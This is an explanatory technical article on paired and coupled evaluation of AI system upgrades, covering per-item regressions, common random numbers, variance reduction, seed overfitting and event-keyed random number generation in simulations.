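# Paired and coupled evaluation for detecting per-episode regressions in AI systems

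## What a paired comparison is and what counts as a regression

Paired evaluation compares two versions of an AI system by running both on the same tasks, for the same users or from the same random seeds, and calculating the difference within each pair before averaging. Coupled evaluation also makes the two runs share their internal randomness, so that neither version has better luck than the other. People use these methods when they want to replace a working system with a newer one and worry that the newer one will fail where the old one worked. Software engineers call such a failure a regression. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2020) gives the example of photo software whose new version makes fewer mistakes overall but gets some pictures wrong that the old version got right.

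An upgrade can raise a model's average score and still make it worse on some questions, as happened between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran each model 50 times on each of 900 benchmark questions. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change passed a significance test. On 100 olympiad-level mathematics problems, the average share of correct answers rose from 45.7% to 53.0%, with 17 problems getting reliably better and six getting reliably worse. On an instruction-following benchmark, the average rose by 1.9 points, but 8.3% of the prompts got reliably worse.

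The same small average gain can come from very different changes on individual questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, describes three ways a model could gain two points: every question improves slightly, a minority improve a lot while the rest stay the same, or some improve and others get worse, with the gains slightly outweighing the losses. Cacioli's own measurements look like the third. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, two small open models, accuracy on 2,000 exam questions rose by 1.6 points, with 11.0% of the questions reliably better and 10.3% reliably worse. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that grade search results. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite beat version 3.1 overall but misjudged 5.7% of the cases that 3.1 had judged correctly. Such losses are hard to predict. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level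 LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examines five updates within model families on six benchmarks and finds that no single measurement, including the new model's confidence, identified the losses on all of them.

### Episodes, items and couplings

An episode is one complete run of a system on one task, from its starting state to a scored outcome. Answering one exam question is a short episode. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) uses longer ones, in which a language model acts in a text simulation of a household, one command at a time, until it has carried out an instruction, such as cooling a mug and putting it in a cabinet, or has used up its 50 steps. The version now in use is the baseline, and the version that might replace it is the candidate. In that paper, the baseline is a model with its published weights. The candidate is the same model after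 a small edit to those weights, and the model wrote that edit itself.

An item is a fixed task or prompt that an evaluator can run many times. AI systems behave partly at random, so the same version of a system may pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. Its pass probability on that item is the chance that it passes, taken over all the randomness in a run. Much of this randomness comes from a pseudorandom generator, a program that computes a sequence of random-looking numbers from a starting number called the seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence.

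Fan and colleagues ran each household task 48 times per version, with the same 48 seeds for both. The candidate completed 45.2% of its episodes and the baseline 41.6%. Each figure describes the marginal distribution, meaning the outcomes of one version taken alone. When the episodes are paired by task and seed, the baseline failed and the candidate succeeded in 15.5% of pairs, and the reverse happened in 11.9%. These two rates also differ by 3.6 points, but they can't be calculated from the two averages because they depend on the joint distribution, meaning how the outcomes of the two versions occur together. The candidate did better than the baseline on 60% of the tasks and worse on 29%.

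A coupling is a rule that gives two random outcomes a joint distribution while leaving the distribution of each unchanged. *An invitation to coupling and copulas* (2015) gives a simple example in which two biased coins share one number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each coin lands heads if the number is below that coin's chance of heads. Each coin's chance of heads stays the same, but the two now tend to land the same way. The same holds for language models that share their random draws. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that sharing changes only which output of one model is paired with which output of the other, so each model's abilities stay the same.

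### Three claims about an upgrade

"The candidate is better" can mean at least three things. Write B for the baseline's score in an episode and C for the candidate's.

1. The candidate is better on average: E[C] > E[B].
2. The candidate's distribution of outcomes is better: for every threshold t, the chance that C reaches t is at least as high as the chance that B does, and for some t it is higher.
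3. The candidate is no worse in each episode: C ≥ B every time, under the same circumstances.

The second claim describes what decision theorists call first-order stochastic dominance. The third is close to statewise dominance, which also requires a strictly better result in at least one state. With that strict improvement, the third claim implies the second. The second implies the first if the averages are finite, but neither implication holds in reverse.

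Suppose the baseline scores 60 out of 100 on every run, and the candidate scores 100 on seven runs in ten and 0 on the other three. The candidate's average is 70, so the first claim holds. But the chance of scoring at least 60 has dropped from 1 to 0.7, so the second claim fails. The first claim can hold without the second only when scores are graded. If an episode either passes or fails, the pass rate describes the whole distribution, so a higher average implies a better distribution, and the only remaining question is whether the third claim also holds.

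*Exceeding Expectations* (2018), a paper in decision theory, gives an example in which the option with the better distribution of outcomes can still do worse on a given occasion. A Heads ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and a Tails ticket pays $2 if the same toss lands tails; otherwise they pay nothing. The two tickets have the same chance of paying at least $1, and only the Tails ticket can pay $2, so the Tails ticket has the better distribution, but it pays less than the Heads ticket whenever the coin lands heads.

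By a theorem in *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018), one distribution is at least as good as another in this sense if and only if some coupling exists under which the first never scores lower than the second. In the ticket example, moving the $2 prize from tails to heads gives such a coupling. The second claim is therefore that the episodes could be matched so that none gets worse, whereas the third is that none gets worse under the matching that actually holds.

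*Exceeding Expectations* gives an argument that the actual matching should not matter to a rational chooser, since a payoff is worth the same whichever chance event produces it. That seems right for one person facing a single gamble. It is less convincing when the episodes belong to different customers, because a customer whose booking now fails gains nothing from another customer's success.

### Two meanings of "regression"

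A probability regression is an item on which the candidate's pass probability, its tendency to pass over many runs, is lower than the baseline's. An outcome regression is a single episode in which the candidate fails where the baseline would have succeeded, or scores lower than the baseline would have, under the same circumstances.

For a system with no randomness, the distinction disappears because every pass probability is either 0 or 1. Yan and colleagues studied image classifiers of this kind and measured regression by counting negative flips, which are items that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. When a system behaves randomly, one failed run is not enough to establish that an item has got worse. *AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, therefore evaluates whether an agent passes a test with sufficient probability, rather than whether it passed.

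An item with a pass probability of 0.7 under both versions has no probability regression, but it can still have outcome regressions. The number of outcome regressions depends on how the randomness in one run is related to the randomness in the other. The table gives the expected results for 100 pairs of runs, assuming for simplicity that a single draw between 0 and 1 decides each run.

| How the runs get their draws | Both pass | Only the baseline passes | Only the candidate passes | Both fail |
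|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate draw for each run | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 |
| One shared draw; both pass if it is below 0.7 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| One shared draw; the baseline passes if it is below 0.7, the candidate if it is above 0.3 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Each version passes 70 times in every row, but the number of episodes in which the baseline succeeds and the candidate fails is 21, 0 or 30, depending on the row. Two averages limit the number of episodes that got worse to a range, but they do not determine the exact number, as *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) showed for experiments on users.

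The last row could happen if one version did well only on runs where a search tool returns long results, and the other only on runs where it returns short ones. The first row is what an evaluator gets by running the two versions separately, and 21 apparent regressions in 100 is a lot for an item on which nothing has changed. Corvelo Benz and colleagues make the same point with two identical copies of one model under different names. When the copies are sampled separately, one can answer a prompt correctly and the other incorrectly.

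The outcome of a long agent episode can vary between runs even when the agent hasn't changed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each coding agent ten times on 500 software tasks. From those runs, they estimated that one agent, given five attempts at each task, would succeed at least once on 52.9% of the tasks and all five times on 15.5%. On the remaining 37% or so, five runs of the same agent would include both a success and a failure.

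A single pair of separate runs can also miss a real regression. If an item's pass probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the pair shows a success turning into a failure only 36% of the time. Xu and Wu checked how often this matters in practice by picking one of each model's 50 runs and comparing the results with those from all 50. Across three upgrades and three benchmarks, 202 items had become reliably worse. The single runs showed a success turning into a failure on 87 of them, no change on 105, and a failure turning into a success on 10. Of the 175 apparent regressions in the single runs, only those 87 were on reliably worse items, and 8 were on items that had reliably improved.

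The relevant meaning of "regression" depends on the question. A company choosing a version for next month's customers mostly needs pass probabilities, which it can estimate by running each item many times. An investigator who asks whether the old version would have avoided yesterday's failure is asking about an outcome regression. Repeated runs alone do not answer that question, because the answer depends on what "under the same circumstances" includes.

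### What two runs can share

There are six layers that an evaluator can try to hold fixed between the baseline's run and the candidate's.

| Layer | The runs share it when | The usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | both versions receive the same task in the same words | hardly any |
| User | the same person, real or simulated, is at the other end | a real person remembers the first run |
| Starting state | files, databases, accounts and clocks begin alike | some of the state is out of sight |
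| Environment randomness | chance events outside the system turn out alike | outside a simulator, nobody controls them |
| Sampling randomness | the model chooses its words with the same random draws | the provider may not allow it |
| Hardware arithmetic | the processors do the same sums in the same order | other traffic on the server changes the order |

Each further layer that the two runs share rules out one more explanation for a difference between them, which makes the comparison stronger. Each layer is generally harder to share than the one before, but the order is rough, since in a simulator the environment's randomness is easier to fix than a live user. If the runs share only the prompt, a flip from success to failure may be due to chance in any of the other five layers, whereas if they share all six, only the difference between the versions can explain it.

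Adding a simulated user to an evaluation usually adds a second language model, which makes its own random draws. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes experiments that use a single seed, 42, for both the agent's runs and user generation.

The starting state is harder to restore than it sounds. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) reran the recorded code from 71 failed agent episodes in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, without involving a model. Restoring the declared settings reproduced the printed outputs, database changes and test results in 42 cases. Also resetting the random-number generator before every interaction raised the count to 68. Most of the 26-case difference came from login tokens in the printed text. When only database changes and test results were compared, the difference fell to four cases.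 This small difference remained even in a closed simulation where every agent action was already recorded.

When the model has to generate its outputs again, fixing the seed may not make them repeatable. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reset the environment with a common seed so that every method started from the same simulated situation. It also passed a seed to the language model's provider, but the model's outputs still varied.

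One reason is that computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, which can change which word the model chooses. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He, 2025) attributes this variation on model servers mainly to load, because a server processes requests in batches whose size changes with traffic. Bjarnason and colleagues set their models to temperature 0, which removes sampling by always taking the most likely next word, and one agent still solved anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% of the tasks from run to run. Tools and timing may account for part of that spread, since the experiment did not separate their effects from those of rounding.

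In Fan and colleagues' household episodes, the two runs in each pair have the same task and use the same seed for every reply. The shared seed fixes the sampling draws, but the arithmetic can still vary between runs. Some of the 11.9% of pairs that went from completed to not completed might therefore have done so even if both runs had used the unchanged agent.

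## How shared random numbers reduce noise in a comparison

When two versions run with the same random draws, luck that raises one version's score often raises the other's too, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of that noise. Simulation researchers call this method common random numbers and have long used it to compare designs for queues, repair shops and warehouses, mainly because they then need fewer runs to estimate an average difference.

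### The variance of a difference

As before, write B for the baseline's score in an episode and C for the candidate's, and let μ_B and μ_C be their averages. The variance of a score is its average squared distance from its own average. The difference C − B lies (C − μ_C) − (B − μ_B) away from its average. Squaring that expression and averaging gives

Var(C − B) = Var(C) + Var(B) − 2Cov(B, C).

The covariance, Cov(B, C), is the average of (B − μ_B)(C − μ_C). It is positive when the two versions tend to score above their averages in the same episodes, and zero when they run on separate draws. *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers* (Glasserman and Yao, 1992) points out that each system determines its own variance, so the experimenter can control only the covariance.

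Coupling the two versions by sharing random draws doesn't change either version's average, so the average difference, E[C] − E[B], stays the same. It changes only how much estimates of that difference vary.

Suppose each version's score has a variance of 100, which is a standard deviation of 10. With separate draws, the difference has a variance of 200. If shared draws produce a correlation of 0.9 between the two scores, the covariance is 0.9 × 10 × 10 = 90, and the variance of the difference falls to 100 + 100 − 180 = 20. Averaging over n independent pairs divides the variance by n, so a standard error of one point requires 200 pairs with separate draws but only 20 with shared ones. The reduction depends heavily on the correlation. When the two variances are equal, a correlation of 0.5 only halves the number of pairs needed.

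For episodes that either pass or fail, the formula has a simple reading. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The difference is then −1 for an outcome regression, +1 for a newly gained success and 0 otherwise, which gives

Var(C − B) = share lost + share gained − (net gain)².

The noise in the comparison therefore comes from the flips. For the unchanged item with a pass probability of 0.7, the variance of the difference is 0.42 with separate draws and 0 when both versions pass on the same draws. In Fan and colleagues' household episodes, 11.9% of pairs were losses and 15.5% were gains, which gives a variance of about 0.27, compared with 0.49 for two unrelated runs. Those pairs shared a task as well as a seed. Sharing a task or a benchmark question reduces noise by the same formula, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the reduction came from the seed.

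### When sharing draws makes the noise worse

The covariance can be negative, in which case sharing random numbers makes the comparison noisier. Suppose a number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, decides each run. The baseline succeeds when u is below 0.5, and the candidate succeeds when u is above 0.5. Each score has a variance of 0.25, so with separate draws the difference has a variance of 0.5. If the two versions share u, exactly one of them succeeds in each episode. The difference is then always +1 or −1, so its variance is 1, and the evaluator needs twice as many episodes as with separate draws for the same precision.

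Giving the candidate 1 − u instead of u easily fixes this example. Its pass probability stays at one half, but both versions now succeed together, so the variance drops to 0. This works only because we know which draws help which version here. Evaluators rarely know that about a real system.

Experienced researchers can misjudge which systems will benefit from shared random numbers. Heidelberger and Iglehart (1978), in *Comparing Stochastic Systems Using Regenerative Simulation with Common Random Numbers*, calculated the effect for several standard models. For queues with limited room and for a repair shop, shared draws cut the variance to between 3% and 19% of its level with separate draws. For warehouses, the variance stayed at 96% to 97% of that level. They had expected a larger reduction there, since it seems fair to test two restocking policies against the same customer demand.

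The cause was the restocking rule, under which each policy refills the warehouse once stock falls below a trigger level. If one warehouse is close to its trigger level and the other is well above, the same large order causes the first to refill but only lowers the stock in the second. Identical demand then moves the two stock levels in opposite directions, which cancels most of the positive correlation.

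### Monotonicity and continuity

Glasserman and Yao identify two properties that make shared draws work. The first is monotonicity, which here means that raising any one draw, with the others held fixed, never lowers either version's score. (It is just as good if raising a draw never increases either score.) A short argument shows why this helps. Take a single draw u and a second, independent draw u′, and consider the product

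(B(u) − B(u′)) × (C(u) − C(u′)).

Both factors have the same sign, or one of them is zero, so the product is never negative. Its average is 2Cov(B, C), so the covariance cannot be negative. The result extends to any number of independent draws. Sharing them therefore never adds noise to the comparison, though it may not remove much.

A queue with one server has this property if the simulator turns larger draws into longer times. Each customer leaves at a time equal to

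own service time + the later of (own arrival, previous customer's departure).

Lengthening a service or delaying an arrival never makes a customer leave earlier, so two such queues respond to the same random draws in the same direction. This guarantee fails when two classes of customers share the queue and the comparison treats them separately. If customers of one class arrive sooner, they can delay customers of the other, so a single draw can speed up some departures and delay others. Glasserman and Yao warn that sharing draws may then increase the variance, and advise experimenters to check what happens when events change order.

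The other property is continuity, which means that two nearly identical systems produce nearly identical results from the same draws. Glasserman and Yao show that, under mild technical conditions, the variance of the difference then shrinks to zero as the systems become more alike, even without monotonicity. With separate draws, it does not shrink to zero, because even two copies of the same system can produce different results from different draws.

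Shared random numbers matter most for small upgrades, where noise can easily hide the improvement. Suppose an item's pass probability rises from 0.70 to 0.72 and each version passes when its random draw u is below its pass probability. With shared draws, only 2% of pairs change from fail to pass, and the variance of the difference in outcomes is about 0.02. With separate draws, the variance is about 0.41, which requires roughly 21 times as many episodes for the same precision. As the improvement h shrinks, the number of episodes needed to detect it grows like 1/h² with separate draws but only like 1/h with shared ones.

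Graded scores can reduce the variance further. If the score in every run changes by no more than a fixed multiple of h, the variance falls like h², and the number of episodes needed to detect the improvement stops growing as h shrinks. Glasserman and Yao prove a slightly more general version of this variance result, in which the multiple may vary from run to run. Pass-or-fail scores cannot meet the condition, because they jump from 0 to 1.

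An evaluator can't safely assume either property for an AI agent. A small change in a model's weights can change one command, and that command can change everything that follows. In the household episodes, 27% of pairs ended differently despite their shared seeds. Once two runs diverge, the next number in the random stream may also drive a different event in each. An evaluator can still measure the correlation in a small pilot and use separate draws if it is negative.

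### Other couplings

Common random numbers are one of many possible couplings, and Ehrlichman and Henderson (2008), in *Comparing Two Systems Using Gaussian Copulae*, searched for others that reduce the variance further. In one of their examples, the first system's score is the sum of two independent standard normal draws divided by √2, and the second system's score is a single standard normal draw. The variance of the difference is 2 if the systems use separate draws, and about 0.59 with common random numbers, where the second system reuses the first system's first draw. The two scores have the same distribution, so the second system can instead use the first system's score as its draw, which reduces the variance to 0.

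Another of Ehrlichman and Henderson's examples shows common random numbers increasing variance, though by less than in the half-and-half case. One system succeeds when u is between 0.5 and 0.6, and the other when u is between 0.7 and 0.8. The difference between their results has a variance of 0.18 with separate draws and 0.20 with a shared u, because sharing u means the two systems never succeed together. The best coupling in the family they searched gives 0.15. Making the two successes coincide would reduce the variance to 0, but that requires knowing which draws lead to success in each system.

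Searching for a better coupling can be worthwhile even where common random numbers already work well. In a small network with four random quantities, the variance was 5.3 with separate draws, 0.57 with common random numbers and 0.28 with the best coupling found. However, the search requires repeated simulations of both systems and control over their inputs. Someone testing a large language model through a provider's interface usually lacks that control.

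The lowest-variance coupling can also be a poor choice for counting regressions. For pass-or-fail episodes, it is the coupling with the fewest flips. If the candidate's pass probability on an item is at least as high as the baseline's, this coupling shows no outcome regressions, even if the actual matching contains some.

### Shared seeds in training experiments

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the benefit in TaxAI, a simulated economy in which a government and 100 households learn by trial and error. The government learns how to tax and spend, while the households learn how much to work and save. Sharma trained the system with and without letting the government pay a universal basic income, under three government goals: raising GDP, reducing inequality, or both. For each goal, the two versions used the same 22 seeds. The correlations between their results,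 for GDP and for wealth inequality, ranged from 0.68 to 0.99.

The table shows the estimated effect of basic income on the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything.

| Government's goal | Correlation | Estimated effect | Paired 95% interval | Independent 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP and equality | 0.96 | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
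| GDP only | 0.68 | −0.024 | −0.054 to 0.006 | −0.075 to 0.027 |

Both intervals in each row come from the same 44 runs, so their estimates are identical, but the independent interval treats the runs as unrelated. Under the combined goal, the paired interval shows a clear fall in inequality, while the independent interval is consistent with either a rise or a fall. The independent interval is about 4.6 times as wide, and because width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, matching the paired precision would take roughly 21 times as many runs. Under the GDP goal, where the correlation was lower, pairing narrowed the interval by only about 40% and still did not show whether inequality rose or fell.

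Each seed in Sharma's experiment controls a whole training run, including the starting weights, the events in the economy and the course of learning. The experiment therefore compares two training procedures, each of which produces a different policy for every seed. But when a company chooses between a baseline and a candidate that are already trained, the two can share only the randomness in their episodes.

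The high correlations may not carry over to that problem. Sharma suggests that learning settles into one of a few tax regimes and that the seed largely determines which one. As evidence, adding basic income under the same seed typically changed average GDP by less than 15% of the variation between seeds. For wealth inequality, the figure was 50% to 70%. Two finished policies have already settled, so this source of correlation is gone. Sharma also cautions that the study covers only one simulator and that a negative correlation would make pairing worse than independent runs.

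### Identical seeds in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by rewarding good results. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2000), an early method built on shared random draws, compares fixed policies rather than training procedures. It uses a simulator that takes its random numbers as an input instead of generating them. Before searching for a good policy, it draws a set of scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a list of random numbers for the steps that follow. It then tests every policy on the same scenarios.

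When every test uses the same random numbers, testing a policy twice gives the same score, so standard optimisation methods can search for the best policy. Ng and Jordan used 30 scenarios to train policies that rode a simulated bicycle to a goal one kilometre away. They repeated the search ten times and tested each policy on 50 rides. The longest of the 500 rides was about 1.07 km, whereas policies from earlier work by other researchers typically travelled about 7 km before reaching the goal.

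How the simulator uses its random numbers also matters. In a small maze, Ng and Jordan scrambled each number before the simulator used it. The scrambling was designed to leave the probability of every move the same, but it made the outcome a much more jagged function of the number drawn, and the search found somewhat worse policies.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to comparisons between learning algorithms. It recommends calculating the difference for each seed and reporting a confidence interval for the average difference. Many researchers draw a separate interval for each algorithm and check whether the two overlap, but this can miss a real difference. A seed with a difficult starting position may make both algorithms perform badly while the better one stays ahead, and separate intervals count that shared difficulty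 as noise. Patterson and colleagues prefer an interval to a significance test alone because it also shows how large the difference is. They also suggest separate seeds for the agent and its environment, so that a larger network, which needs more random draws for its starting weights, begins in the same situation as a smaller one.

### Overfitting to a fixed set of seeds

If an evaluator chooses two versions before drawing the seeds, even a small set of seeds gives an unbiased estimate of the average difference. The estimate can be biased if the seeds influence which version the evaluator chooses. Suppose 1,000 candidates each have a pass probability of 0.5 and succeed or fail independently on the same ten seeds. There is about a 62% chance that at least one candidate passes all ten, and a team that picks it will see a pass rate of 100% when the true rate is 50%.

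Ng and Jordan prove that no finite number of scenarios rules this out in general. They construct a game in which every action wins or loses one point with equal probability, so every policy's true average is 0. Each action has its own set of losing draws, which covers half of the interval from 0 to 1. The game has infinitely many actions, so whatever numbers are in the fixed list, at least one action loses on none of them. The policy that always takes this action wins in every scenario, so its estimated value is 1.

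They also prove that if there are only two possible actions and the class of policies is simple enough, a moderate number of scenarios gives accurate estimates for all the policies at once, however complicated the environment is. With infinitely many actions, their guarantee also requires the simulated world to respond smoothly to its inputs. For a finite list of policies, the error is at most of the order of √(log K / m), where K is the number of policies and m the number of scenarios. Testing ten times as many policies therefore requires only modestly more scenarios, but a long search still needs more than a handful.

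In *Policy Search using Paired Comparisons*, Strens and Moore (2002) found overfitting to the fixed scenarios in practice when they tested PEGASUS on two control problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and a chase between a pursuer and an evader. They also found several ways to reduce it. One is to change the scenarios during learning, which can produce policies that do better in new situations. Strens and Moore also examined this remedy in *Direct Policy Search Using Paired Statistical Tests*.

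Fresh seeds keep the benefit of pairing, because the variance formula only requires the baseline and the candidate to share draws within each pair. However, the evaluator has to rerun the baseline on every new set of seeds. A team can limit these reruns by using a fixed set during development, where repeatable scores make faults easier to find, and saving a fresh set for the final comparison. That final set has to stay out of the selection process. Patterson and colleagues warn researchers not to tune the seed, which is what a team does if it keeps drawing new seeds until the candidate wins.

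## Keeping random numbers aligned after two runs diverge

Two runs that start from the same seed can still use different random numbers for the same event. An ordinary pseudorandom generator is stateful, which means that each draw moves it forward one place in a sequence set by the seed. The order of events in the run therefore determines which event gets which number. If the candidate makes one draw that the baseline doesn't, the numbers for all its later events shift by one place.

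Suppose an agent handles customer requests in a simulated office where tools sometimes fail. The simulator draws a number between 0 and 1 for each tool call. A refund fails if its number is below 0.3, and any other call fails if its number is below 0.1. The baseline finds the customer's order, issues a refund and sends an email. The candidate does the same but checks the refund policy before issuing the refund.

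| Draw | Number | Baseline | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | finds the order: works | finds the order: works |
| 2 | 0.41 | issues the refund: works | checks the policy: works |
| 3 | 0.17 | sends the email: works | issues the refund: fails |
| 4 | 0.88 | (no call) | sends the email: works |

The policy check was harmless, but it used the random number, 0.41, that would have made the refund succeed. An evaluator who pairs these runs by seed would wrongly blame the candidate for the failure. Over many seeds, the baseline's refund succeeds and the candidate's fails in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of pairs, the same rate as with separate seeds. If both refunds used the same random number, the candidate's would never fail when the baseline's succeeded.

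An intervention can also remove a draw. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives an example from disease modelling, where researchers simulate the same population with and without a vaccine. The first draw decides whether person 1 catches the disease. If so, the second draw sets the incubation time and the third decides whether person 2 catches it. If a vaccine protects person 1, the model draws no incubation time, so person 2 gets the second draw instead of the third. Vaccinating person 1 can therefore change whether person 2 catches the disease, even though neither can infect the other in this model.

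Misaligned draws do not bias the average difference between two versions. In the office, each version still faces a 30% chance that a refund fails. But the comparison becomes noisier, and individual pairs no longer show what the candidate would have done under the same circumstances. Buffalo and colleagues warn that misalignment can even make the covariance negative, in which case sharing a seed adds noise.

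Pairing by seed alone can still work well if the seed determines much of the outcome early, as it may have in Sharma's training runs, but an evaluator can't count on that when comparing two agents that are already trained.

### A separate stream for each source of randomness

One remedy is to give each source of randomness its own generator. If refunds, emails and lookups draw from separate streams, the candidate's policy check uses a number from the lookup stream and does not change the refund's number. Patterson and colleagues advise using separate seeds for the agent and the environment, which is a simple version of this method.

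Draws can still shift within a stream. Suppose both versions must issue two refunds and the first refund fails. The candidate retries it, while the baseline moves on to the second. The candidate's retry then uses the random number that the baseline used for its second refund, so the two versions' second refunds get different numbers. A separate stream for each order would fix this case, but the designer has to foresee every way two runs might differ. Buffalo and colleagues consider this error-prone and hard to check in a complex simulation.

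Drawing random numbers earlier can also help. If two versions of a queue serve the same customers in different orders, the simulator can draw each customer's service time on arrival instead of when service begins. Each customer then has the same service time in both runs.

### Random numbers keyed to events

A stronger remedy is to calculate each number directly from the identity of the event that needs it. This requires a counter-based generator, which has no place in a sequence to lose. It is a fixed function that always returns the same number for the same inputs, regardless of what the program has already drawn. Buffalo and colleagues give it two inputs, the seed and an identifier for the event:

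U_e = g(seed, event identity)

Here U_e is the random number for event e, and g mixes its inputs so thoroughly that the numbers for different events behave like independent draws. A simulator satisfies their condition, which they call execution invariance, if two runs with the same seed give the same number to every event that occurs in both, regardless of what happened earlier in either run.

In the office, the identifier might be "refund, order 1182, first attempt". Both versions then get 0.41 for the refund, and the refund succeeds in both runs. The policy check has its own identifier, so adding it doesn't change any other draw. If an event needs two random numbers, such as one for whether a call fails and one for how long the failure lasts, each number gets its own identifier.

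The extra computing time is small. In the figures that Buffalo and colleagues cite, Philox, a common counter-based generator, is about half as fast as the Mersenne Twister, a standard stateful generator, while Threefry, another counter-based generator, is about 5% faster than the Twister. Building the identifiers also takes some time, but very little compared with running a language model.

Aligned draws also show which individual events a change affects. Suppose the baseline's refund tool fails when its random number is below 0.3, and the candidate's fails when it is below 0.2. If both runs use the same number, only the baseline fails from 0.2 up to 0.3, and the outcomes match for all other numbers. The candidate's tool can therefore prevent a failed refund but never cause one. A trial on real patients can't show which infections a vaccine prevented, because each patient is observed either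 with the vaccine or without it.

*Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) uses event-keyed draws in a simulated back office with 13 tools and faults such as temporary errors, rate limits and outages. Each identifier combines the tool, the resource it acts on and a count of repeated calls. It leaves out free text so that an agent can't get a different draw by rewording its request. An early version keyed faults to a call's position in the episode. Sakib listed this as a defect and changed it, since the fifth call might be a refund in one run and a lookup in another.

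Sakib then measured how much of the variation in an agent's scores came from these faults. The agent, a language model with two billion parameters, attempted each of 16 tasks eight times under each of eight fault schedules. The schedule explained 33% to 38% of the variance in scores before training and 44% to 53% after. Giving two runs the same schedule removes that part of the variance from the difference between them. Without a shared schedule, an evaluator would need about 1.5 to 1.6 times as many pairs for the same precision before training, and 1.8 to 2.1 times as many after.

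These savings are modest because the runs did not share the random draws used to sample the model's words. Even so, they may be larger than in other environments, since Sakib chose a mix of faults that would noticeably affect scores. The figures compare runs of the same model, and comparing two different versions could save less if they respond differently to the same fault.

### The placebo check

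Buffalo and colleagues describe a simple way to detect misaligned random numbers. The researcher adds a change that should have no effect and reruns the simulation with the same seed. Their example is a vaccine with zero efficacy. The program draws an extra random number for each vaccinated person to decide whether the vaccine works. Since it never does, any difference in the results must come from misaligned draws.

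An evaluator could test whether an extra event shifts later draws by making the simulated office run a hidden lookup before the refund. The agent must not see the lookup's result, because extra text could change what a language model does next. With the stateful generator in the table, the lookup uses the draw 0.41, so the refund gets 0.17 and fails. With event-keyed draws, the lookup leaves the rest of the run unchanged.

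The draws may be misaligned even if the results don't change. A misaligned refund has the same result as before whenever the old and new numbers are both above 0.3 or both below it, which happens on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of seeds. A check that looks only at whether the refund worked would therefore miss the fault 58% of the time on a single seed, but only about 0.4% of the time on ten. Comparing the numbers themselves would reveal it more quickly. Either check covers only the parts of the program that the placebo reaches, so a hidden lookup would not reveal a fault in how the simulator handles retries.

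### Sampling methods that use a variable number of draws

Some sampling methods use a varying number of random draws. Rejection sampling, for example, proposes a value, uses further randomness to decide whether to accept it, and repeats until it accepts one. A small change in the probabilities can change the number of attempts. With a stateful generator, every later event then receives different draws.

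Keying every attempt to its event prevents the shift from spreading to other events, but the value sampled for that event can still change abruptly. If one run accepts its first proposal and the other accepts its second, the two values may be nearly unrelated, even though they are drawn from almost the same distribution.

A blog post about simulated drug trials, *Coupling simulations and the "reparametrisation trick"* (2025), recommends passing one uniform draw per quantity through the quantile function, which turns a draw of 0.8 into the distribution's 80th percentile. Each quantity then always uses one draw, and a slight change in the distribution usually changes the result only slightly.

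The post tests this with the hypergeometric distribution, which describes the number of white balls drawn from a mixed urn without replacement. In the statistical language R, these counts stay close under a shared seed when the urn is small, but R switches to another algorithm for larger urns and they no longer do. For an urn with 200 white and 200 black balls, the post compared drawing 69 balls with drawing 70. Counts generated with the quantile function were equal or differed by one in all 1,000 pairs.

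### Deciding which events are the same

Some events happen in only one of the two runs. The candidate's policy check, for example, has no counterpart in the baseline's run. Similarly, if a vaccine saves someone who later has children, those children don't exist in the run where that person died. Event-keyed draws keep these extra events from changing the random numbers used for other events, but the extra events themselves still have nothing to be compared with.

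New people and objects also need identifiers that stay the same across runs. In an example from *Common Random Numbers*, part of the documentation for the Vivarium simulation framework, John Smith is the 500th person to enter a simulated population and is born two years after the start. If an intervention doubles the birth rate, the 500th person arrives after one year and is someone else. Vivarium therefore identifies people by characteristics the user chooses, such as entry time, age and sex. Buffalo and colleagues suggest building a child's identifier from the parent's identifier and the child's birth order. A simulated office could similarly identify a follow-up message by the message it answers, instead of by a count of all the messages sent so far.

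An identifier can contain too little or too much detail. If a disease model leaves the date out of the identifier for a person's daily infection draw, that person gets the same number every day, which acts as a fixed lifelong susceptibility. If the identifier includes the number of people infected so far, everyone gets different numbers in the two runs once that total differs between them. With enough detail, no event in one run matches an event in the other, and the comparison is no better than one with separate seeds.

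Between these extremes, several identifiers can be reasonable. Buffalo and colleagues consider a patient who has an appointment with one health worker in the first run and another in the second, with the same modelled risk of infection. If the identifier is based on the appointment, the patient gets the same random number in both runs. This assumes that the model already includes everything about the workers that affects the risk. If the identifier is based on the worker, the patient gets a new number in the second run, and the appointment no longer counts as the same event in both runs.

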